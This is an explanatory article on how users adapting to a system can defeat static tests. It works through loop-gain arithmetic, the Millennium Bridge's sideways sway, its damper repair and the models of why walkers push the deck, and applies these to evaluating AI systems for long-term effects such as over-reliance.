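# Failures that appear when users adapt: the Millennium Bridge, risk compensation and AI systems

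## How a system can pass its tests and fail with its users

Some systems pass all their makers' tests but fail in ordinary use because users change their behavior in response to the system. Bridge engineers and road-safety researchers have each studied a well-known case.

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000, swayed sideways under large crowds and closed two days later. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021), Belykh, Bocian and colleagues argue that walkers increased the sway just by trying to keep their balance on the moving deck.

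In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had used up the benefit of new car safety standards by driving more intensively, so that the standards had no overall effect. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about the same question in HIV prevention, calls his results erroneous, but the behaviour he described, now known as risk compensation, turns up in some later studies and not in others, according to the literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*

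Both are cases of user adaptation, which is a lasting or momentary change in a person's behaviour caused by their experience of the system. People who use AI systems may adapt too. A chatbot's reply shapes the user's next message, and someone whose coding assistant has been right for a month may stop reading its output closely.

### Static tests and closed loops

In a static test, the tester fixes the inputs in advance, and nothing the system does can change them. A crash test is static because the laboratory sets the speed, and the car hits the barrier at that speed no matter how safe it feels to drive. A list of a thousand questions for a language model is also static, because the model's answer to one question doesn't change the next.

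In a closed loop, a system's actions change its users' behaviour, which becomes the system's next input. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) models credit scoring and similar services this way. People see the AI system's outputs and react to them, though they are free to ignore them. After some delay, the developer retrains the system on a record of those reactions, which may contain only totals.

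A large or realistic test can still leave out how users react to the system. McRobie, Morgenthal and colleagues (2013), in *Parallels between wind and crowd loading of bridges*, describe how a designer might first check a footbridge against the sideways force of a single "bad walker". A more careful designer simulates a whole crowd, drawing walking speeds, pacing frequencies and forces at random. The simulated crowd is a much richer test, but it is still static because none of its members reacts to the deck.

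A test with real people can also miss how users adapt. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) class a study with human participants as static if it examines only single replies. They would count an automated test with simulated users as interactive if it captures how users and the system adapt to each other and researchers check the results against real users. They report that most safety evaluations of generative AI look at individual responses to prompts that researchers wrote.

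### What a static test leaves out

Suppose a disturbance of size 1 enters a closed loop. A deck shifts a little, say, or a chatbot flatters someone slightly more than it should. People react, and part of the disturbance comes back. The loop gain, g, is the fraction that returns after one trip round the loop. That returning g produces g² on the next trip, then g³, and the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

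The right-hand side has a short derivation. The total, T, is the original disturbance plus the fraction g of T that comes back, so T = 1 + gT, which gives T = 1/(1 − g). Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derives the same result for the climate, but he calls g the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the total.

| Loop gain g | Result of a static test | Total with users in the loop |
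|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 or above | 1 | no limit |

At g = 0.5 the returns shrink quickly (0.5, 0.25, 0.125) and the total settles at 2. At g = 0.9 they shrink more slowly and the total settles at 10. At g = 1 each trip brings back the whole disturbance, so the sum grows by 1 every time. Above 1 each return is bigger than the last, and the formula gives a meaningless total (−10 at g = 1.1) because T = 1 + gT holds only if the sum settles at a final value.

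Roe notes that in a real system, some other process must eventually stop the growth. On the Millennium Bridge, it stopped because people had difficulty walking. Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith, engineers at Arup, which designed the bridge, report in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that beyond a certain level of sway, many people held on to the balustrades.

The middle column of the table shows the problem with static tests. Without a user, the system responds to the disturbance, but nothing feeds back into it. The test therefore measures only the first term of the series, which is 1 for any value of g. This measurement is correct because, as Roe stresses, adding a feedback changes only the input the system receives, not the system's own sensitivity. But a larger static test only measures the 1 more precisely, and two systems with the same score can behave very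 differently once people use them.

Near g = 1, small errors in estimating g also cause large errors in the total. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 moves the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. Separate reactions also amplify each other. In an example of Roe's, one feedback alone multiplies the response by 1.5 and another by 2, but together they multiply it by 6, because their loop gains (1/3 and 1/2) add up to 5/6. A tester who studied each reaction separately would have no reason to expect a sixfold response.

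A positive loop gain does not necessarily cause runaway growth, and g can also be negative. When it is negative, users counteract the disturbance, as when a reader spots one odd answer and checks the next more carefully. This helps if the disturbance is a fault, but if it is a benefit, such as the lives that better brakes should save, the same kind of response reduces the benefit, which is roughly the worry about drivers.

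### How adaptation defeats the test

Users who adapt to a system can produce inputs that did not exist before. On solid ground, a walker's sideways pushes follow the walker's own pacing rhythm. On a swaying deck, the walker also exerts an extra sideways force in time with the deck. Belykh and colleagues show that these extra forces need not cancel across a crowd, even if nobody walks in step. Recordings of people walking on a pavement do not contain this force. In a long conversation with a chatbot, a user's tenth message depends partly on the nine replies before it, so a test author who writes all ten messages in advance has to guess how a user would respond to those replies.

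*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) examines a different gap, which appears when a system helps generate its own test data. If the system never enters some state, the data cannot show whether the component responsible for that state works. In the paper's audit, 17 of 72 combinations of operating regime and component failed the "clean reference" check, so the evaluation covered only part of the system.

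Users who adapt to a system can also change how much care they take. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) describes a general tendency of people to adjust the risks they take to how safe they feel. Suppose a drafting tool makes 10 errors in 100 ordinary documents, and its wary user catches 8, so 2 get through. The developer then halves the errors to 5. The documents are still ordinary, but the user comes to trust the tool and catches only 2 errors, so 3 get through. A static test correctly records an improvement from 10 errors to 5, even though the finished documents now contain more errors.

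Adaptation can also make a small effect grow, which happens when g is close to 1 or above it. When footsteps coincide by chance, a bridge moves too little for anyone to bother reporting it. But according to the Arup engineers in Ingenia, the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck, so more movement brought more force, which brought more movement. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a slight bias in one chatbot reply can reasonably call it minor, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that repeated exposure to such biases can shape how a person makes decisions, for instance in hiring.

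### How long a trip takes, and how many people it needs

The slower the feedback loop between users and a system, the longer a test has to run. People adjust their balance quickly. The Millennium Bridge's main sideways movements had frequencies between 0.49 and 1.05 cycles per second, so each swing took one to two seconds. Habits form more slowly and may take weeks.

At g = 0.9, the running total of the series needs 21 returns to reach nine-tenths of its final value. If each trip around the loop takes one second, the total gets there in 21 seconds, and anyone who lets the loop close will notice. If each trip takes a week, it needs nearly five months. A one-afternoon trial with real users would reveal the effect of the fast loop but miss that of the slow one.

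The effects that worry people about AI often develop slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply passes a standard safety evaluation, yet together the conversations gradually shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly expects over-reliance to build up over thousands of everyday interactions. It says existing tools can track inputs and outputs but struggle with feedback and behavioural adaptation.

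In some loops the gain depends on how many people take part. Belykh and colleagues write the total damping of a bridge, meaning its capacity to lose the energy of a vibration, as

c_T = c₀ + Nσ̄,

where c₀ is the bridge's own damping, N is the number of walkers and σ̄ is the average contribution of each. That contribution is usually negative, because walkers on average add energy. The damping falls to zero at the critical number, N_crit = −c₀/σ̄, and beyond it the vibration grows.

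Combining the two expressions gives a damping of c₀(1 − N/N_crit). The response to a steady push at the bridge's natural frequency varies inversely with damping, so N/N_crit plays the same role as g. At half the critical number, the bridge responds twice as strongly as it would empty, and at nine-tenths, ten times as strongly. A tiny sway is still tiny when doubled, which may be why the Arup engineers writing in Ingenia saw no evidence of the effect below the critical number. They warn that a bridge's good record under smaller crowds does not show how it will behave under a critical one.

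Studying one user and scaling the result up to a crowd is also risky. McRobie and colleagues discuss experiments in which single walkers used a treadmill on a platform that moved sideways by set amounts. These experiments measure how hard a person pushes for a given movement, which is one half of the feedback loop, and offer a way to estimate the loop gain without the movement growing out of control. The values were lower, often considerably lower, than those Arup had measured with crowds on the bridge. In the laboratory, nearby objects give visual cues, the treadmill fixes the pace, and a person walking alone has nobody to avoid or follow. McRobie and colleagues think it prudent for designers to use the higher values from the crowd.

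The number of users who adapt could matter in the same way for some AI systems. If a developer retrains a credit-scoring model on aggregate behaviour, one applicant's change of habit hardly affects the next version, but the same change by half the applicants may shift it.

### Why this is neither an attack nor a rare input

An attack can also be a closed loop, because attackers respond to what the system does. But attackers look for an input that will break the system, while the walkers on the Millennium Bridge wanted to stay upright.

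Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish misuse of AI from well-meaning use that leads to harm. Using a model to plan a biological attack is misuse. A well-meaning person might put off seeing a professional because they rely on an empathetic model for mental health support, and a well-meaning manager might make a discriminatory hiring decision because they trust a model's biased judgement.

The distinction matters for testing because, as they note, evaluations that involve people or run over several turns are often red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A red team has little reason to chat amiably with a companion app for three months. The usual defences against attackers, such as refusing a request or banning an account, also help little when every request is reasonable.

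Rare inputs that occur whether or not the system exists will probably appear in a large enough test. If one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, a test on 30,000 randomly chosen inputs has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But data from before people encountered the system, however large the sample, cannot include inputs that they produce only in response to it. To collect those, a tester has to let people, or a good simulation of them, respond to the system.

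## What happened on the Millennium Bridge and how it was repaired

At the opening ceremony on 10 June 2000, more than 1,000 people stood on the southern half of the Millennium Bridge behind a band. When they set off, the deck began to sway sideways. Arup's engineers wrote in Ingenia that up to 100,000 people crossed the bridge that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. At its densest, the crowd had 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre of deck.

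The bridge has three spans, and each can swing in several patterns, called modes. Each mode has its own natural frequency, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). The 108 m south span swayed mostly at 0.77 Hz and the 144 m centre span at 0.49 Hz. The 81 m north span swayed on fewer occasions, at 1.05 Hz. Video showed the south span moving about 50 mm to either side, and the centre span about 75 mm in another, faster mode near 1 Hz. Taylor, whose company later made the dampers for the repair, reports in *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the highest sideways acceleration was 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

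The sway died down whenever the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge's vertical movement was about what its designers had predicted. On 11 June fewer people were allowed on the bridge at once, but the sway still returned occasionally. The bridge closed on 12 June and did not reopen until 22 February 2002.

### What the designers had checked

Two separate teams at Arup had analysed the design, as had a second engineering firm, Mott MacDonald. In *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, a public statement issued after the closure, the design team reported that the bridge more than met every applicable code, but that the codes did not address this kind of movement. The engineers then repeated their checks and compared the predictions with measurements of the finished bridge. They found only small differences, none of which could explain the sway.

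All three analyses left out the sideways force from pedestrians, so although they were good protection against mistakes in calculation, they were much less use against this omission. Engineers at the time had reasons to leave the force out. They had traditionally worried about soldiers marching in step, which had brought down the Broughton Suspension Bridge in England in 1831 by shaking it vertically. In ordinary walking the sideways force is about a tenth of the vertical one, and Belykh and colleagues explain that engineers assumed its effect would be negligible unless people walked in step.

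The available data could not have corrected them. *Vibration serviceability of footbridges under human-induced excitation* (Živanović, Pavic and Reynolds, 2005) reviewed about 200 references and found that researchers had measured walking forces almost entirely on rigid surfaces. The forces might be different on a footbridge that moves noticeably. Researchers had also seldom studied large groups.

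Other bridges had swayed like this before. A 1972 report described a footbridge at Erlach, Germany, that swayed strongly at 1.12 Hz with 300 to 400 people crossing. Film from 1975 shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge, swaying at about 0.7 Hz under a crowd of demonstrators. A 1993 report described the Toda Park Bridge in Japan moving more than 10 mm at 0.9 Hz with up to 2,000 people on it.

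These cases had not changed the codes by 2000, and the Arup engineers say this is because few practising bridge engineers had heard of them. Embarrassment may also have played a part. At a press conference, Arup's Tony Fitzpatrick described a Japanese footbridge that had a similar problem in 1989. Bridge design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reports that he said the client forbade the engineers to publicise their results. The magazine does not name the bridge, so it's unclear whether this was Toda Park, whose results were published.

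Even an engineer who had read all the reports would have struggled to use them, because they described the phenomenon but gave no figure for the force to use in a calculation. The bridges also looked very different from one another. They included an arch-supported girder, a box girder and a cable-stayed deck, but all had a sideways natural frequency of about 0.5 to 1.1 Hz.

### Shaking the bridge, then walking on it

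Arup began its tests in the summer of 2000. People walked over moving surfaces at Imperial College and the University of Southampton, and engineers used mechanical shakers on the bridge. One shaker came from the Building Research Establishment, which had designed it to imitate crowds in sports stands. *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*, a student case study from Penn State, describes another that drove a 1,000 kg mass back and forth.

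A shaker pushes the deck with a known force at a chosen frequency. The operator changes the frequency until the deck responds most strongly, which locates a natural frequency. The shape of the response around that point gives the damping. The results confirmed the properties the designers had calculated.

The equation of motion shows why this could not explain the sway. For one mode, with sideways displacement x, it is

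Mẍ + Cẋ + Kx = F(t),

where M is the mass taking part in the mode, C its damping, K its stiffness and F(t) the force applied. Dots stand for rates of change, so ẋ is the deck's velocity and ẍ its acceleration. With a shaker, the operator decides F(t), and the deck's movement then reveals M, C and K.

Part of a walker's force, however, depends on how fast the deck is moving. If each walker adds a force proportional to ẋ, that force belongs on the left-hand side, where it reduces the damping:

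Mẍ + (C − Nμk)ẋ + Kx = remaining forces.

N is the number of walkers, k is the strength of their reaction to the deck, and μ allows for where they are standing. On an empty bridge N is zero and the term disappears, so the engineers could not have learned anything about k by shaking the deck, however long they shook it. The shaker test is static in this sense, although it takes place on the real bridge.

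Arup tested the bridge with people walking on it, starting with 100 in July 2000. Newland, who followed the tests as independent adviser to the bridge's trust, describes the usual procedure in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. A counted group walked across one span and back, and the engineers gradually added more people. On the north span, the deck's acceleration rose only slightly until 166 people were walking, then rose so sharply that the engineers stopped the test. Newland estimates that the north span could hold about 700 people.

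The test was deliberately unfavourable because the walkers were told to keep a steady speed that matched the span's natural frequency, unlike a crowd walking freely. But they could react to the deck's movement, which no earlier test of the bridge had allowed.

The crowd tests also gave Arup a value for k. Energy from the walkers has to go somewhere: the bridge's damping absorbs some, and any surplus makes the swing grow. The engineers already knew the damping from earlier measurements, and accelerometers on the deck recorded the swing. From these they worked out the walkers' total force, divided it by the number of people and plotted the result against the deck's velocity. The points fell roughly along a straight line, so

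F = kV,

where F is the average sideways force per walker and V is the deck's sideways velocity.

Low and Burnton's *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* uses k = 300 newton-seconds per metre (Ns/m). A deck swinging 20 mm to either side at 0.8 Hz reaches about 0.1 m/s, and each walker then adds a small force of about 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram bag. Arup's engineers believed that the force grew partly because people fell into step with the deck. Later researchers dispute this, but measurements showed that the force rises in proportion to the deck's speed, whichever explanation is right.

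### Working out the critical number

At the critical number, walkers supply energy exactly as fast as the bridge loses it.

Let V now be the deck's peak velocity at the point that swings furthest. At walker i's position the peak velocity is φᵢV, where φᵢ runs from 0 at a point that doesn't move to 1 at the point that moves most. By the force law, this walker pushes with a peak force of kφᵢV in time with the deck's velocity. Power is force times velocity, and over a full cycle the average is half the product of the two peaks, or ½kφᵢ²V². Adding up all N walkers gives

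power in = ½NμkV²,

where μ is the average of φᵢ² over the crowd. Meanwhile damping removes

power out = ½CV², with C = 4πcfM.

When the two are equal, ½V² cancels and leaves the formula that Low and Burnton give:

N = 4πcfM/(μk).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Critical number of people walking on the deck |
| c | Damping ratio: the bridge's damping as a fraction of critical damping, which is just enough to stop a displaced deck from swinging back past its resting position |
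| f | Natural frequency of the sideways mode, in Hz, without the walkers' mass |
| M | Modal mass: the mass that effectively takes part in the mode, in kg |
| μ | Average of φᵢ²: 0.5 for people spread evenly along a mode shaped like a sine wave, 1 if everyone is where the deck moves most |
| k | Sideways force per walker for each unit of deck velocity, in Ns/m |

This is the same critical number as N_crit = −c₀/σ̄, with C in place of c₀ and −μk in place of σ̄.

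For an example, take the bridge parameters that Belykh and colleagues used in their simulations: a damping C of 29,251 Ns/m, a modal mass of 113,000 kg and a frequency of about 1.035 Hz, close to that of the north span. With k = 300 Ns/m and μ = 0.5,

N = 29,251/(0.5 × 300) ≈ 195.

The crowd test on the north span became unstable at 166, so the prediction is about 17% too high. That looks like decent agreement, but it depends heavily on the damping. A C of 29,251 Ns/m corresponds to a damping ratio of about 2%, and other published figures for the bridge are lower. Newland gives 1% or less for most of the original modes, Bridge design & Engineering about 1%, and Taylor about 0.5%. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives these results:

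| Damping ratio | Where the figure comes from | Critical number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Taylor | 49 |
| 1% | Bridge design & Engineering | 98 |
| 1.7% | Worked backwards from the crowd test | 166 |
| 2% | Belykh and colleagues | 195 |

Some of the mismatch could come from k, which Low and Burnton say varies with frequency, although they propose a single value for design. Arup also measured k on this same bridge, so even a perfect match would only have shown that its measurements were consistent with each other. The energy balance is sound, but a designer who has the damping wrong by a factor of two will get the critical number wrong by the same factor. Low and Burnton warn that reliable damping figures are unlikely to be available at the design stage.

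### Why there is no critical amplitude

The formula contains no V because, under this force law, the deck's stability doesn't depend on how much it is already swaying. If the sway doubles, each walker pushes twice as hard on a deck moving twice as fast, so the energy coming in quadruples. The energy lost to damping also quadruples. A sway of any size therefore dies away if fewer than N people are on the deck and grows if more than N are.

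In the crowd tests, though, the deck did not always start to sway as soon as the number of walkers passed the threshold. Low and Burnton suggest that people may not respond to very small movements, and that something else, perhaps the wind, has to move the deck first. If so, the straight-line law would not hold at the smallest amplitudes. Low and Burnton tell designers to assume that something will always trigger the sway.

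Slow growth may also explain some of the delay. In the equation of motion, the sway grows in proportion to e^((Nμk − C)t/2M), where t is the time in seconds. In the example above, a crowd 10% over the critical number would take about 54 seconds to double the sway. If the first movement were a fraction of a millimetre, several minutes could pass before anyone noticed. A short test with slightly too many people on the deck could therefore end before the sway became noticeable, and the engineers could wrongly conclude that the bridge was stable with that many people on it.

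### Why Arup chose dampers

The simplest remedy was to allow fewer people on the bridge. Taylor reports that the owner would not accept this even temporarily. The project team also considered motors that would push against the sway, but the technology of the time could control only one or two modes on a bridge this size, and the motors would have needed a guaranteed power supply. The remaining options were to stiffen the bridge or add damping.

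Stiffening would have raised the bridge's natural frequencies above the frequency of the sideways force from people's footsteps. Most people take no more than about two steps a second. Left and right steps push in opposite directions, so the sideways force repeats once every two steps, or at most about 1 Hz. Low and Burnton asked the Royal School of Military Music for the British Army's fastest marching pace, which is 140 steps a minute and produces a sideways force at 1.17 Hz. Arup set the limit at 1.3 Hz.

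The centre span's lowest sideways frequency was 0.49 Hz, and it would have had to rise almost threefold. Frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so tripling it would take nine times the stiffness, and in practice more than ten times because the extra steel would add mass. Conventional bracing between the edges of the deck would have added only a few per cent. Stiffening the bridge enough would have required large new structures, and people admired the bridge for its thinness. Taylor adds that new piers would have obstructed shipping.

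Stiffening by a smaller amount would have done little. Rewriting the formula in terms of stiffness gives

N = 2c√(KM)/(μk),

so doubling the stiffness K raises the critical number by only 41%, whereas doubling the damping ratio c doubles it.

Arup installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like the shock absorbers in a car. Movement forces fluid through small openings, which turns the energy into heat. Most of the dampers are under the deck, where steel frames transfer the sideways movement of a 16 m length to a single damper. The dampers had to respond to movements as small as 0.025 mm, because a damper that stuck during small movements would have let the sway start. Taylor's company adapted a design with flexible metal seals that it had built for satellites.

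The engineers also added tuned mass dampers, which are heavy weights on springs that absorb energy at one chosen frequency. Four pairs act sideways on the centre span. Another 26 pairs act vertically. Arup had seen no evidence of a similar vertical instability, but added these as a precaution because other researchers believed crowds could cause one. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) reports that Arup first tested a few dampers on the bridge, and they performed as calculated.

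The amount of damping needed depended on how many people the bridge should be able to carry. Arup designed for two people per square metre over the whole deck, well above the 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day. Its tests suggested that the crowd pushes less hard above about 1.8, because people packed that tightly have trouble walking, so a design for two should cover the worst case.

Arup calculated that this required more than 20% of critical damping for the slowest mode. The formula gives a similar damping ratio, about 19.5%, with f = 0.49 Hz, μ = 0.5, k = 300 Ns/m, 1,152 people and a modal mass of 144 tonnes. The number of people assumes two per square metre on a span 144 m long and 4 m wide. The bridge weighs two tonnes per metre, and the modal mass is half the span's mass because the mode is shaped like half a sine wave.

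Not every client will want to pay for that. The IJburg Cycle Bridge in Amsterdam also has dampers, but its designers, after talking to the client, chose a crowd density of 0.5 people per square metre because they expected mainly bicycles. Low and Burnton say there isn't enough information to choose this figure properly, and they want clients to be involved in the choice. The safe crowd size therefore depends partly on what the client is willing to pay for, and it holds only as long as people use the bridge as expected.

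### The test before reopening

In January 2002 a group of 700 people tested the repaired bridge by walking over it at various speeds. A severe storm then hit the bridge, with gusts of around 120 km/h. Neither the walk nor the storm revealed a problem.

On 30 January, 2,000 people, many of them from nearby offices, crossed the bridge three times, at about 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 m/s. People with reflective flags walked among them to keep the pace, and police and rescue boats waited downstream. The fourth crossing was probably the closest the test programme came to ordinary use. The organisers stopped controlling the speed and announced that there was more food on the other side, first come, first served.

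The agreed limit for sideways movement was an average acceleration (root mean square, over one minute) of 0.025 g. Newland reports that the measurements were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits. Taylor reports that the peak fell from 0.25 g before the repair to 0.006 g after it. Taylor was describing his own company's product, but Newland, who had no such interest, also judged the repair a success.

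The crowd reached about 1.5 people per square metre, which matches the opening day but is below the design load of two. Between those densities, confidence in the bridge is based on the measured damping and the force law. This is much better evidence than engineers had in June 2000, when nobody had measured the force.

### Why a good record proves little

The north span illustrates the Arup engineers' warning about relying on a bridge's record under smaller crowds. A test with 150 people would have shown slightly more movement in the deck and no reason to worry, but 16 more people made it unusable.

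Old bridges can also sway under crowds. The Auckland Harbour Bridge carries road traffic and only rarely pedestrians. Czaplewski and Bocian (2025), in *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading*, report that it swayed again during a march in 2004 and a demonstration in 2022. Decades of heavy traffic don't show how a bridge will behave under a walking crowd, because cars do not push back when the deck moves. At the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, crowds returning from a balloon festival set off two sideways modes of vibration at once. The trust that runs the bridge now closes it at the festival's peak times, a remedy that the Millennium Bridge's owner had refused.

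### What design guidance requires now

Britain now has guidance on the problem. European countries share structural standards, the Eurocodes, to which each country can add a national annex. When Barker and Mackenzie (2008) explained the draft British annex, the Eurocode itself had no provisions on pedestrian comfort for footbridges. In *AD 428a lateral and torsional vibration of half through truss footbridges*, Hendy tells designers to check for unstable sideways movement using clause NA.2.44.7 of the British annex. If a bridge's lowest sideways or twisting frequency is below 3 Hz, he also recommends that they consider leaving room for dampers, in case the finished bridge needs them.

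Czaplewski and Bocian consider the British rules arguably the most advanced. In the model behind them, a bridge can become unstable even if people don't walk in step. But the model's final calibration used only a limited set of measurements from the Millennium Bridge, so it is uncertain how well it applies to other bridges.

Guidance is weaker elsewhere. Many countries that use the Eurocodes have no national annex on the subject. As of July 2025, the proposal for the next generation of Eurocodes was an optional annex based on two European research projects that had ended more than 15 years earlier. Czaplewski and Bocian object that its load models treat the crowd as a regular, repeating force and do not properly include people's reactions to the deck. A designer who followed it could therefore miss movement that those reactions cause.

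They cite the Squibb Park Bridge in Brooklyn as an example of what can go wrong when codes lag behind. It opened in 2013, thirteen years after the Millennium Bridge. Its designers meant the deck to bounce gently, but the bouncing and sideways sway grew until they became a safety concern. The bridge closed for a $2.5 million repair, reopened in 2017 and was taken down in 2019 over doubts about its structure. Its owner recovered $1.95 million from the designer in a settlement that did not determine who was at fault.

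## Why walkers push a moving bridge further

Arup's crowd tests showed that walkers push harder as the deck moves faster, but not why. One explanation is that people fall into step with the deck, so their pushes add up instead of mostly cancelling out. The other is that people keep their own rhythms but adjust where they place their feet to stay balanced, which feeds energy into the deck even if no two people are in step.

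### Falling into step

Arup's engineers thought that falling into step was at least part of the answer, and in 2005 the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz and his colleagues modelled this idea. *Explaining Why the Millennium Bridge Wobbled* (2005), a Cornell University article, gives their account of the opening day. A few people happened to walk in step, which made the deck sway slightly. With enough people on the bridge, the sway became strong enough to force the others into step, and this made it stronger still. In the model, the critical number was about 160 walkers, close to the 166 in Arup's test.

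Strogatz and his colleagues built on a theory by the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto. It concerns oscillators, meaning anything that repeats a cycle, such as a flashing firefly or a person walking. An oscillator's phase, θ, is an angle that records how far through its cycle it has got. To measure how closely a crowd is in step, draw each person's phase as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face and average the arrows. The length of the average arrow is the order parameter, r:

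r e^(iψ) = (1/N) Σ e^(iθᵢ),

where N is the number of people and ψ is the direction of the average arrow. If everyone is in step, r is 1. If the phases are scattered, r is close to 0, though chance usually keeps it a little above. For people walking at random it is typically about 1/√N, or 0.1 for a crowd of 100.

In Kuramoto's model, each oscillator speeds up or slows down towards the average:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + a r sin(ψ − θᵢ).

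Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural rhythm and a is the strength of the coupling. The pull is proportional to r, so oscillators already in step pull others into step. If the coupling is weak, the differences between their natural rhythms keep them out of step. Above a critical strength, a group synchronizes and r rises.

Walkers on a bridge feel the deck's movement, so in the bridge model the deck does the coupling. Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2017), in *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge*, set out the version that Strogatz and his co-authors published in 2007:

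dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − cᵢẍ cos(θᵢ + ξᵢ),

where ẍ is the deck's acceleration, cᵢ is how strongly the walker reacts to it and ξᵢ is a lag. The force on the deck is the sum of the walkers' pushes, each proportional to cos θᵢ. A walker's push therefore always has the same strength, and only its timing can change.

One weakness of the model is that it gives a critical number of walkers only if their natural rhythms differ. If the rhythms were all the same, even a very small crowd would synchronize. The mathematics also assumes a continuous spread of rhythms, which amounts to an infinite crowd. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (Abdulrehem and Ott, 2008) uses that assumption to reduce the model to a few equations.

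### Keeping your balance

Four days after the bridge opened, the Nobel laureate physicist Brian Josephson rejected the first explanation in a letter quoted by Belykh and colleagues. He wrote that the problem "has little to do with crowds walking in step" and compared it to several people standing up at once in a small boat. The boat rocks, they move to keep their balance, and their movements can make the rocking worse.

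John Macdonald, an engineer at the University of Bristol, later proposed a mechanism for this idea in *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians*. He treated a walker as an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stiff leg that pivots over the foot. An inverted pendulum is always falling, and a walker stops the fall by putting the other foot down in the right place. In Macdonald's model, people on a swaying bridge use the same rule for placing their feet as on solid ground, and they don't change the timing of their steps.

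Belykh and colleagues explain the basic effect with two mirror-image walkers. The example here uses their average walker, with a mass m of 76.9 kg and an effective leg length L of 1.17 m. In their simplest model, a standing foot pushes the deck sideways, away from the body, with a force of mg/L (about 645 newtons) for each metre between the foot and the point below the body's centre of mass.

1. Anna puts her left foot down 50 mm to the left of her centre of mass. At the same moment, Ben puts his right foot down 50 mm to the right of his. Anna pushes the deck left with 32 newtons and Ben pushes it right with 32 newtons, so the total is zero.
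2. The deck moves 10 mm to the left and carries both feet with it. Their bodies lag behind because of inertia. To keep the sums simple, suppose their bodies don't move at all.
3. Anna's foot is now 60 mm from her centre of mass, so her push to the left rises to 39 newtons. Ben's foot is only 40 mm from his, so his push to the right falls to 26 newtons.
4. The deck now feels a total push of 13 newtons to the left, which is the way it is already moving.

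If the deck had moved right, Ben's push would have grown and Anna's would have shrunk, and the total would have pointed right.

If Anna and Ben kept the same feet down, the deck would give this energy back on its return swing. But they soon switch feet, and each new footfall starts from wherever the deck is by then. In this simplified case, a walker gives the deck ½(mg/L)d² of energy per step, where d is the deck's net shift between the foot landing and lifting. This energy is positive whichever way the deck shifts, and zero only if the deck is back where it started when the foot lifts.

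This also explains why the sideways pushes of a large crowd don't all cancel out. The ordinary pushes of people walking at random mostly do, though *Reactions of Standing Bipeds on Moving Platforms to Keep Their Balance* points out that they don't add up to zero. By the usual rule for random sums, the remainder grows only with √N, where N is the number of people. For 2,000 people, it is about as strong as the push of 45 people in step. But the extra pushes caused by the deck's movement all tend to point the way the deck is going, so their total grows with N.

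### Where the next foot goes

Real walkers' bodies do move, and people choose where to step next. The rule in Macdonald's model comes from experiments by Hof and colleagues on how people keep their balance. A walker puts the next foot at

body position + √(L/g) × sideways velocity of the body ± a small margin.

For the average walker, √(L/g) is 0.35 seconds, so someone whose body is moving sideways 0.1 m/s faster than usual steps about 35 mm further out. The margin is about 16 mm.

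On a moving deck, a walker can judge that velocity against the deck or against the surroundings. In Belykh and colleagues' simulation of a deck swaying 6 mm to either side at 0.4 Hz, a walker who used the surroundings added energy to the deck, while one who used the deck removed energy from it. The explanation therefore depends on which reference people actually use, and Belykh and colleagues acknowledge that experimental evidence is limited.

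The best evidence they cite is from Bocian, Macdonald and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental identification of the behaviour of and lateral forces from freely-walking pedestrians*. Bocian and colleagues let the treadmill belt follow each person's pace, and in some tests gave walkers a headset showing a bridge over water, to avoid the fixed pace and stationary surroundings of earlier treadmill experiments. The treadmill swayed 10 mm to either side at 0.9 Hz.

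Walkers did not fall into step with the treadmill's swing. One participant, whose results the paper gives in detail, took 1.063 strides per second on the moving treadmill without the headset, almost the same as the 1.056 on a still one. But the width of the steps rose and fell 0.163 times per second, exactly the difference between the stride rate and the treadmill's 0.9 swings per second. This would be expected if people keep their own rhythm and adjust their feet to wherever the deck is in its swing. The strongest sideways push was about double the strongest on still ground. The same pattern appeared with the headset on, though less clearly.

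The participants' behaviour fits the rule that adds energy, but Bocian and colleagues tested only one combination of frequency and amplitude. They say people might still fall into step if the ground moved further.

### The three parts of a walker's damping

Belykh and colleagues split σ, the damping that each walker contributes, into three parts, σ = σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃.

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
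| σ₁ | The direct effect of the deck's velocity on the sideways foot force, with the timing of steps unchanged |
| σ₂ | Changes in the timing of the walker's side-to-side movement |
| σ₃ | Changes in the walker's forward movement |

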